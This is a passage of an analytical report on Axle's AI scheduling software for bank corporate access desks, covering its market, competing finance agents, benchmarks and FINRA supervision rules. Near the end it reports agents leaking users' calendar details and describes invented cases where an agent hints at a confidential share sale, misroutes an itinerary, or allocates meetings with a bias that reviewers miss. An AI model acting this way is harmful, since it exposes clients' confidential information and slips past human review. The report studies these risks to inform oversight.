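Software can check such negotiation more reliably when messages have a fixed format. In one version of the meeting task in *MASBench* (2026), agents first report broad periods when they are free, then propose exact slots, and finally vote yes or no on each. Ordinary code can read these replies, so the software doesn't depend on a model's summary of who agreed to what.

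This design relies least on the language model of the three and is probably the safest for a bank. A misread email can still put a wrong constraint into the solver, but the error affects a few meetings and the sender can correct it.

Axle does not disclose which design it uses. Its announcement lists investor priorities, availability, capacity and business rules as inputs, which match the weights and constraints of the standard formulation, but it doesn't mention a solver or explain what the AI does. Axle also promises schedules in minutes, but that speed doesn't show which design it uses, since a conventional solver timetabled an event with 302 meetings in about five seconds.

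## Axle's product and record, 2024 to 2026

Sam Shapiro worked on the corporate access desk at Goldman Sachs before starting Axle. He told AlleyWatch that the job showed him how much investor meetings were worth to the bank and its clients, and how much work they took to arrange. He concluded that investors across Wall Street wanted far more access than desks could deliver by hand. He founded Axle in 2023 with Chris Piper, its chief technology officer, and Chris Goodkind, whom the company lists as CIO.

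Axle announced its first funding in January 2024, a $1.5 million pre-seed round, which startups often raise while still testing a product. Jackson Gates, the founder of Manresa Ventures in San Francisco, led the round, and the other backers included Axle's initial customers. Gates had met the founders while they were signing up their first trial customers and working out what to charge. AlleyWatch puts Axle's total reported funding at $10.5 million, which is the sum of this round and the $9 million from 2026.

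### From a client database to AI agents

In January 2024, Axle's product was a customer database (a CRM) with tools for messages, marketing, scheduling and reports. Shapiro mentioned AI in that month's announcement only to argue that it made conversations with managers more important. By November 2026, AI was central to how Axle described the software.

| | January 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
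| Customers | Listed companies, investment firms, banks and investor relations advisers | Banks and brokers |
| Events | Non-deal roadshows, conferences and post-earnings callbacks | Conferences, deal and non-deal roadshows, field trips, analyst marketing and expert meetings |
| Client records | Axle's own database | Links to the bank's existing database |
| Role of AI | None mentioned | Agents that help choose investors and build schedules |

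Preqin's *Axle Tech, Inc*, a database profile written before the 2026 round, lists tools for tracking, changing and cancelling meeting requests, and AI features for writing up meetings and asking questions about them. The profile wrongly puts Axle in the semiconductor industry and wrongly names Goodkind as chief executive, so its account of the product may also be unreliable. Axle's 2026 announcement doesn't mention the AI meeting notes.

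Axle's change in customers may matter as much as its AI. In 2024 Axle sold to all sides of the market, and Gates praised it for solving a problem that investor relations teams shared with banks' desks. It now presents itself as a sell-side product. Axle hasn't explained the change, but it is consistent with the trouble Meetyl and ingage had displacing the banks. Banks also run the big conferences, where software can save the most work.

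### What each part of the software does

**Investor targeting.** The software suggests which investors to approach about an event, based on data about which institutions own which shares, investors' profiles and their past dealings with the bank. If a maker of heart valves is visiting Boston, for example, a useful list would include local funds that own its competitors and whose analysts came to the bank's last healthcare conference. The holdings data lag because large managers in the United States report most of their shareholdings up to 45 days after each quarter ends, so the list may include a fund that has since sold out of the sector.

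Bank staff already do this work. B. Riley, an American financial firm, advertises a corporate access team that analyses a company's shareholders, researches possible new ones and recommends schedules. Axle's software could do the first pass faster and cover more funds than a salesperson can remember.

Axle's software drafts a meeting timetable from investors' requests and the bank's rules. The bank presumably writes these rules, including any that favour its best clients. Axle also says its agents drive "smarter targeting and allocation decisions", which could mean that the software grants requests itself or only recommends which to grant.

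At many banks, one person is responsible for the schedule of investor meetings. Deutsche Bank listed a "One-on-One Manager" as a contact for its May 2025 financial services conference in New York, which included executives from more than 80 companies, and gave a separate email address for schedules. With software like Axle's, that person would check the timetable instead of building it.

**Event management** covers event websites, registration, communications, agendas, logistics and check-in. Axle lists it among its "key AI features", but conventional software can do all of it. Staff enter the event details, and attendees register themselves.

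Axle's client portals let investors browse a bank's upcoming events, request meetings and contact its staff. The bank decides which requests to grant. Stanciuc reported that clients can use the portals without logging in, which saves an analyst who deals with 20 banks from needing 20 passwords. This could also be a weakness, because a link that works without a password may work for anyone who receives it, and that person could infer from a fund's list of meetings what it may be about to buy or sell. Neither Stanciuc's article nor Axle's announcement explains how a portal checks who is using it.

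**Links to client records.** Axle now connects to a bank's customer database and combines contacts, investor profiles and past dealings. Banks that choose Axle no longer have to copy their records across by hand, which reduces the advantage of Tier1 Events. The links make no decisions, but Axle's other functions depend on them. If a bank has entered the same fund under three names, the targeting tool may treat one important client as three minor ones.

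**Reporting and valuation.** The software uses records of meetings and attendance to report how much each client used the service and to help the bank estimate its commercial value. Axle hasn't published a method. The simplest would divide a client's commissions by its number of meetings, which gave $4,000 a meeting in the invented broker vote earlier. A better method would give more weight to an hour alone with a chief executive than to a seat in a group of six. But the weights affect the total, and a bank that wants to be paid more has a reason to choose weights that raise it.

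### Where a person has to approve

AlleyWatch reports that someone reviews and approves invitations, schedules and reports before they go out. This detail appears in the introduction to its interview with Shapiro and not in Axle's own announcement, though it probably came from the company. One would expect such a review in a product for banks, where a wrong email to a large client is expensive.

How much protection the step gives depends on what the reviewer can see. A person looking at 60 proposed invitations can spot a fund that shouldn't be there, but would find it much harder to notice one that the software left out, because it isn't on the page. Schedules are hard to check because they are long. Axle promises drafts in minutes, but at 30 seconds a meeting, someone would need almost seven hours to check a timetable of 800 meetings, roughly the estimate for RBC's conference. A reviewer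 would probably look only at the most important clients and at whatever the software flags as unusual.

### What exists and what is planned

Axle already advertises versions of the agents and valuation tools that the new money is meant to pay for. The current valuation tool could give a bank's managers a rough idea of what access earns from each client. The planned one could estimate the value of individual meetings, which the bank would then show to the client. That is more ambitious, because a fund can compare the bank's figure with its own broker vote and dispute it. Until Axle shows the features publicly, it is safest to treat scheduling, event management, the portal and basic reporting as existing products, and detailed valuation as a plan.

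### Who uses it

Axle claims more than a dozen sell-side customers, including three of North America's largest banks. It names none of them, and no bank confirmed in the coverage of the round that it uses the product. AlleyWatch repeated the figures, while Stanciuc attributed the claim about large banks to the company and noted that it hadn't named them. Large banks often forbid suppliers to use their names in publicity, so the missing names aren't strong evidence against Axle, but without them outsiders can't ask a customer how well the software works.

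It is also unclear what counts as a customer, which could be a bank that runs all its conferences on Axle or a single team that uses it for a few roadshows. Axle says many customers are now extending it across their access, sales, research, events and capital markets teams, which suggests that at least some began with fewer teams.

Axle's figure of thousands of events a year is easy to believe. Investec alone holds about 500 investor roadshows a year, according to its *equity sales* page, so twelve similarly active banks would hold about 6,000, before counting conferences. Axle could therefore reach "thousands" even if its customers used it for only part of their work. But the figure counts a conference with 800 meetings and a roadshow with eight as one event each, so it is a poor measure of how much difficult scheduling the software has done.

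Axle also claims that the investors at these events manage trillions of dollars. A single BlackRock analyst at one conference would make this true, because BlackRock, the largest asset manager, manages more than $10 trillion. Corpaxe, the older shared calendar, claims more than 600 research providers and investor users who manage $48 trillion. Corpaxe does a different job, and its figures are also self-reported, but they show that Axle is still a small part of this market.

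Axle's announcement said that many customers were expanding their use of the product and replacing two to three systems as they did so. AlleyWatch made the claim broader, saying that customers in general replace two to three each. Stanciuc gave the most specific case, a bank that began using Axle in 2026 and dropped three other providers within months. If accurate, this is the best sign of the product's quality, since a bank takes a risk when it cancels software that works. But it is only one unnamed bank, and nobody has said which products it dropped or whether they included a full scheduling system or just a registration tool.

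The other endorsements come from investors in the company. Tim Young, a founding partner at Eniac, praised how quickly Axle was winning the trust of demanding financial institutions. Eniac may have seen contracts and spoken to customers before investing, so its investment is some evidence in Axle's favor, but Young's quotation adds little to that. The initial customers who backed the 2024 round also had a financial interest in Axle's success. Axle's announcement doesn't include figures for revenue, renewals or hours saved per conference, which would be more useful.

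### Whether relationships become more valuable

Axle argues that a bank's financial models are worth less if any fund can get a decent one from an AI system. It says the bank's main product then becomes its network of investors and company managers, which AI can't copy. According to Axle, manual work limits how much access to that network a bank can provide, and software can remove the limit.

The first part is plausible. Shapiro made a version of it in 2024, and some investors seem to value meetings more than written research. But access could make up a larger share of what investors pay without bringing in more money. Suppose a fund spends 40% of its $6 million research budget, or $2.4 million, on access. If cheap AI analysis lets the fund cut the budget to $4 million, access could rise to 60% and still bring in only $2.4 million. The banks would then depend more on their relationships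 for income, but their total income from the fund would fall by a third.

The broker vote is a further difficulty because banks can win points only from each other. The first banks to use good software may gain some points, but the advantage mostly disappears once their rivals have it too, although all of them may still save on staff. Axle can sell to every bank, so this isn't a problem for the company, but the product becomes less valuable to each new customer as a way to increase commissions.

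### Whether software can supply more meetings

Shapiro told AlleyWatch that there was "enormous untapped demand for access", held back by the manual work of arranging it. Software can reduce that work, but a meeting also needs an hour of an executive's time and an hour of an investor's. The number of meetings is limited by whichever is scarcest: the capacity to arrange them, executives' time or investors' time.

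In a hypothetical example, a bank's desk has enough staff to arrange 5,000 meetings a year, the companies it works with offer 6,000 slots, and investors would accept 7,000 meetings. Staff time is the limit, as Shapiro argues. If software doubles what the staff can handle, meetings rise only to 6,000, a gain of 20%, because the executives have no more time to give. Any further automation saves labour but adds no meetings.

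Even that gain is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes investors will take any free slot. Demand concentrates on popular companies, and better software doesn't give those companies more slots. The unused slots are mostly with companies that fewer investors have asked to see.

Companies set the number of meeting slots themselves. In the IR Impact survey cited earlier, they spent an average of 17.5 days on roadshows in 2025, including virtual ones. At eight meetings a day, that is 140 slots a year per company, and a chief executive with a business to run may not want to add more. Other vendors also assume that slots are scarce. WeConvene's *Investor Meeting Management Software* describes companies that reserve the chief executive's calendar for top shareholders and priority targets and offer other investors the finance chief or the investor relations team. WeConvene recommends software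 that enforces these limits when an investor tries to book.

A bank can still fit more meetings into the same hours by filling slots left empty by late cancellations. If a day has seven meetings and room for eight, filling the last slot adds 14%. The bank can also hold more group meetings, though Deutsche Bank's conference already offered them. Much of the value of a private meeting seems to come from the investor's own questions, so six people in one slot probably don't get six times the benefit.

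Shapiro's argument works best for small companies. A roadshow for a small company may take a desk about as much work as one for a large company, but the trading that follows earns the bank far less. A bank may therefore turn down a small company even when its managers have plenty of time and some investors want to meet them. If software halved the work, more of these roadshows would be worth running. Meetings with outside experts could also grow, because a bank can find more doctors or former purchasing managers to speak, whereas each company has only one chief executive.

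Investors' time is harder to expand, and Irwin's small survey suggests that most already get more meeting offers than they can use. Axle's announcement refers to "scarce investor attention", which is hard to reconcile with enormous untapped demand. Both descriptions can be true if investors want more of certain meetings and fewer of the rest. In that case, targeting may be the most valuable part of Axle's product, because it could help a bank send fewer invitations and fill more of its existing meeting slots.

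## Competition, reliability and supervision of AI agents in banks

Choosing which investors to invite may be the most valuable thing Axle's software does, but it is also one of the easiest for a general-purpose AI product to copy. A banker whose AI agent can read email, calendars and client records could ask it which funds to approach before a roadshow. By late 2026, several much larger companies were selling such agents to banks.

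### Who else sells agents to bankers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released ten agent templates for financial firms in May 2026. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* describes one that builds target lists and drafts pitchbooks (slide decks that bankers show clients), and another that prepares briefs before client calls. The target lists probably contain companies rather than investors, but finding investors for a roadshow is similar work. Anthropic also announced an Outlook add-in to arrange meetings and draft replies, but it wasn't ready at launch. Claude can connect to a bank's client records and can now search more than 100,000 transcripts of interviews with industry experts. Some investors may find their answer in a transcript and skip the expert call that Axle's software would have scheduled.

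OpenAI followed in September with ChatGPT for Financial Services. *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI developed the product with Morgan Stanley. *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (OpenAI, 2026) names a second bank, Evercore, as a partner and says the work began with investment banking and equity research. OpenAI's *Investment Banking* describes a related plugin that includes a skill for building lists of buyers and investors.

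Model ML, a startup that makes personal agents for bankers, consultants and investors, raised $250 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion. The round was about 28 times the size of Axle's. Tech.eu reported that Model ML's agents are meant to act before anyone asks. When news breaks about a company that a banker follows, for example, the agent can work out what it means and prepare a report. Model ML's annual recurring revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, but the company gave no amounts, so the growth may have started from a small base. Microsoft's venture fund has since invested. According to The Paypers, the agents work inside Outlook, Excel, PowerPoint and Word, and learn about each banker's clients and live deals.

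Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions corporate access in its launch announcement, and coverage of Model ML is mostly about analysis and documents. Their products still overlap with Axle's because they can read the same emails and client records.

### What a general agent can do without an event system

An agent could do much of a corporate access desk's work without special software. The table separates that work from the parts that depend on a shared event system, a single record of requests, slots and attendance.

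| Task | General agent with email, calendars and client records | What a shared event system adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing investors to approach | Can draft a list | A history of who requested and attended earlier events |
| Invitations and replies | Can draft them, and send them if the bank allows it | One record of who has answered |
| A roadshow for one company | Can probably manage it if one person runs the trip | Little, unless several teams are booking meetings |
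| A conference timetable | Can write code for a solver, but needs complete data | A current list of requests, availability and rooms |
| Changes on the day | Can draft messages to everyone affected | A timetable that changes for everyone at once |
| Check-in and reports | Can summarise attendance | The attendance record itself |

Suppose two salespeople at a bank each have a personal agent, and both agents find that a finance chief is free at two o'clock. Each agent offers the time to a different fund, and both funds accept. A shared system prevents this without more capable agents by having them write to the same record, which holds the slot as soon as one agent offers it.

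The agents could instead negotiate with one another. In the calendar test by Zou and colleagues, agents used roughly three messages per participant for each meeting they placed. At that rate, the 800 one-on-ones estimated for RBC's conference would take about 5,000 messages. Even when they succeeded in placing a meeting, the agents moved existing commitments unnecessarily and gave away information about their users' calendars. DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed the most. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed much less, but when some commitments were more disruptive to move than others, it caused more than twice as much avoidable disruption as any other model.

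A hedge fund can avoid such leaks by sharing its available times only with the bank's event system, so other funds learn nothing about its plans.

However, the event system could come from a company other than Axle. SS&C, the owner of Tier1 Events, already lets Claude search deal documents held in another of its products, Intralinks. If SS&C offered a similar connection to Tier1 Events, Claude would have the shared record that it lacks on its own.

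### Specialist or general product

A specialist such as Axle can build rules into its software for handling group meetings, keynotes and companies that refuse to see two rival funds together. A bank that uses a general agent has to write those rules itself and check that the agent follows them. An event system also collects data on requests and attendance, which should improve later target lists.

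OpenAI accepts that finance will need a range of products and encourages software firms to build specialised ones on its models. Axle could therefore be a customer of OpenAI as well as a rival.

The general products have an advantage because many banks will already have one. A bank that has bought ChatGPT or Claude for its analysts has finished the security review and may have connected its client records, so extending the tool to the corporate access desk costs little more. Meeting requests also tend to arrive in Outlook, where Model ML's agents already work. The companies selling these products also have far more money to spend. Model ML alone has raised $350 million in total.

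A general-purpose agent may soon be enough for a desk that mainly runs roadshows. Such agents are less of a threat to Axle at large conferences, where hundreds of people have to work from one timetable. But the agents Axle plans are similar to what its larger rivals already sell, so it will probably need to show that its records of past meetings make its agents noticeably better.

### How well agents do bankers' work

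None of the main tests of finance agents covers corporate access, but some cover similar enough work to show the typical errors. For *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to produce 100 tasks typical of junior staff, such as building a valuation spreadsheet. The tasks took human bankers five hours on average and up to 21. The agents had the documents and search tools a banker would use. An AI grader checked their files against pass-or-fail criteria, usually more than 100 per task, with critical items counting ten times as much as nice-to-have ones.

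The best of the nine models, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half of the criteria, and bankers judged none of its work ready to send to a client. A common problem was inconsistency between files, such as slides that didn't match their source spreadsheet. Such errors would cause serious problems at a conference, where the investor's itinerary, the company's schedule and the list of rooms all have to match.

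Only three of the 100 tasks were about market analysis and investor engagement, and two were about timelines. The results date from April 2026, and OpenAI's finance product now runs on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which would probably do better.

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests agents on questions a financial analyst might research. In June, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 56.3%. Both scores include partial credit. When an answer had to be completely right, every model scored below 46%. The models handled simple retrieval but were unreliable on multi-step questions that required precise numbers and knowledge of industry conventions. By the end of August the top score had risen to 60.6%, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a vendor's guide. The guide also describes a test of complete research reports, in which professional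 analysts scored 2.84 on a four-point scale and AI systems scored 2.31.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.4% on a finance test from Vals AI, according to Anthropic's announcement in May. That score is probably from an earlier version of the test, since the newer Opus 4.8 scored 53.9% on the current one.

Scores can also depend on who does the grading. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) used models from several companies to grade the same AI-made pitch decks. Random letters on the decks hid which version of the system had made each one, and some models graded again with the decks grouped differently. If only one grader scores a new version higher, the gain may reflect that grader's preferences. Lau and colleagues also relied on an AI grader for their detailed scores, though they had bankers judge whether the work was fit for clients.

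Strict scoring is a better guide than partial credit for meeting invitations, because an email with the right company and time but the wrong fund is useless. Drafting an invitation is much easier than valuing a company, so agents should make fewer errors, but the volume is high. An agent that handled 99% of 800 meeting confirmations correctly would still get eight wrong.

### How much freedom firms allow

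Most companies use AI agents but limit what they can do. PYMNTS's *Mural Raises $15 Million to Help Companies Scale Agentic Finance* (2026) describes a survey in which 89% of executives said their companies used agents in at least one area. In late 2025, only 7% were using or piloting them. Yet 78% of companies would let agents read their systems but not act on them, 18% would let agents carry out tasks with a person's approval, and 2% allow them to do routine tasks alone.

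The article gives no sample size and no separate figure for banks, which are probably at least as cautious as other companies. Under the majority's policy, an agent could recommend investors for a roadshow but couldn't email them. Axle's reported approval step would suit the 18%. Anthropic says users of its finance templates similarly approve the work before it reaches a client.

A bank doesn't need one policy for everything. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, whose members are national regulators, distinguishes four levels of human involvement, which Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* summarises. Here is how they might apply to a corporate access desk:

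| Level | How the system acts | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Human in control | It only makes suggestions, which staff may ignore | A list of funds to call |
| Human in the loop | It acts if a person approves | An invitation to meet a chief executive |
| Human on the loop | It acts unless a person objects | A proposed new time after a cancellation |
| Human out of the loop | It acts without any human involvement | A reminder of a room number |

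### What US broker rules require

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, has no separate rulebook for AI agents and applies its existing rules to any technology. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) confirms that a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or an AI system produced them. Steve Randich, FINRA's technology chief, told a conference in October 2026 that firms' supervisory duties had not changed. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that he wants firms to have employees who are accountable for AI processes, and that he thinks this will matter more as agents become more autonomous.

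How a bank must review a message depends on who receives it. Under FINRA Rule 2210, a qualified supervisor must normally approve a written message before it goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. A bank can design its own review procedures for messages sent only to institutional investors. If it doesn't check every one of these messages before sending it, it must train its staff and monitor what goes out.

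Most corporate access invitations go only to institutions, so a bank could apparently let an agent send them without anyone approving each one. Axle's approval step is stricter than this minimum. The content rules apply in every case and forbid false, exaggerated or misleading claims, so an agent may not, for example, tell a fund that the chief executive has only one free slot left when there are four.

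In a July notice, FINRA proposed similar flexibility for retail messages, partly because AI can produce so many of them so quickly. Its *Notices* listed no final version by the start of December, and the change would have little effect on meetings between companies and institutions.

A bank has to supervise how staff use a list of recommended investors, even if the list stays inside the bank and so is not a communication with the public. FINRA Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system that suits the firm's business. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its oversight report for 2026, suggests that firms test AI tools for accuracy and privacy, monitor their output and check regularly for bias. It also advises firms to consider how to track an agent's actions, restrict what it can do and decide where a person should step in. These are suggestions, and Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA post from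 January 2026, states that its observations create no new requirements. Ruppert also notes that agents lack employees' tacit knowledge. An experienced member of a corporate access desk may know, for instance, that a certain portfolio manager never accepts group meetings, even if nobody has recorded it.

The bank must also keep records. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025) explains that AI output can count as any of FINRA's types of communication, each with its own review and retention duties. An invitation that an agent emails to a fund clearly qualifies. The instructions that staff type into the agent are less clear, but Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* uses FINRA's treatment of chatbots to argue that they may count too. FINRA suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording the model version. Without these records, a bank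 might be unable to explain months later why a fund got no meeting.

Banks keep these duties when they buy the software from a vendor. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* advises firms to ask whether any feature of a vendor's product can write to internal systems or start communications. Axle's software sends event messages and connects to client records, so a bank would need to ask about both. SEC examiners will also look at suppliers and, according to Katten's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026), check whether firms' public statements about AI match their practices. A bank that tells clients a person reviews every schedule should therefore be able to prove it.

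The Securities Exchange Act also requires brokers to maintain and enforce written procedures against the misuse of material nonpublic information, such as details of confidential deals. This duty falls on the bank itself and is separate from Regulation FD's limits on what companies disclose. Banks meet it partly through information barriers, which keep staff who know about deals apart from those who trade or sell. OpenAI's finance product lets a bank create separate workspaces for this purpose and turn off an app's ability to read or write data. Axle says that customers are extending its software to capital markets teams, which may know about deals before they are public. The software's permissions would have to maintain the barrier within a single system.

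### Three mistakes and what a reviewer would see

Greenberg Traurig's *AI In UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA published examples of good practice in October that called for meaningful human oversight and warned against treating it as a box-ticking exercise. Three invented cases illustrate how difficult such oversight can be.

In one scenario, a company plans to sell new shares in two weeks, and the bank's capital markets team has put the deal roadshow in the calendar. An agent arranging the chief executive's ordinary meetings reads the entry and tells a fund that management would like to meet "ahead of the offering". A careful reviewer should stop that email. But the agent might leave out those words and invite the ten funds that bought the company's last share issue. Each email would look harmless, but the choice of funds could reveal the deal. The reviewer would probably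 miss this, because staff who arrange ordinary meetings shouldn't know about the deal, and the bank can't explain the danger without telling them.

Even routine messages can carry unnecessary detail. *PiSAs* (2026) tests agents that share information among several users. In one example, an agent arranging an internal meeting asks whether people are free, includes the meeting's title, "Customer Escalation Prep", and invites them to add any other context. One employee's agent replies only that the time is free. At a bank, a title such as "Prospectus review" would be enough to reveal a share sale.

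Denying the agent access to deal records is safer than relying on reviewing its output, since it can't disclose records it hasn't read. But without them, it might book meetings for a week when the company shouldn't be talking to investors. Compliance staff would need a way to block dates without giving a reason, though even an unexplained block could make colleagues suspicious.

In another case, two funds have similar names, and the agent sends one fund's itinerary to the other. The itinerary lists six companies, and the fund it was meant for may be thinking of buying shares in some of them. A reviewer checking a handful of emails would probably notice a Boston pension fund's schedule addressed to a London hedge fund, but is likely to stop reading closely when there are 300 itineraries to approve and nearly all of them are correct.

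Ordinary code is better suited to this check because it can compare every recipient's address with the fund named in the itinerary and hold back any that don't match. It would still miss a schedule sent to the wrong team at the right firm, so the reviewer's time is better spent on large asset managers with several teams. Sending a link that requires a login would also limit the damage, but Stanciuc reported that Axle's client portals don't require one.

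A biased allocation is harder to notice, because no single decision looks wrong. Suppose an AI model ranks meeting requests partly by how many meetings each investor has had before. Pension funds had few in earlier years because they traded little, so the model ranks them low. They get few meetings again, which lowers their ranking the following year. Over a year they make 40% of the requests and receive 25% of the slots. At a company with eight slots, they get two meetings instead of a proportional share of about three. A reviewer would notice if the bank's largest client had no meetings, but probably not if one pension fund had none.

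The bank can find the pattern by comparing how often it grants requests from each type of investor over a year. It can also run the same allocation twice, changing only the investor's type, to see whether the result changes. A gap may reflect the bank's intention to favour clients that pay more commission rather than a fault in the software, and FINRA's AI guidance doesn't specify how banks should share out meetings. Someone therefore has to write down the intended policy before anyone can judge whether the software has departed from it. If a solver makes the allocation, the weights already record much of that policy. A language model that ranks requests from written instructions leaves no comparable record unless the bank requires it to score each request and keeps the scores.
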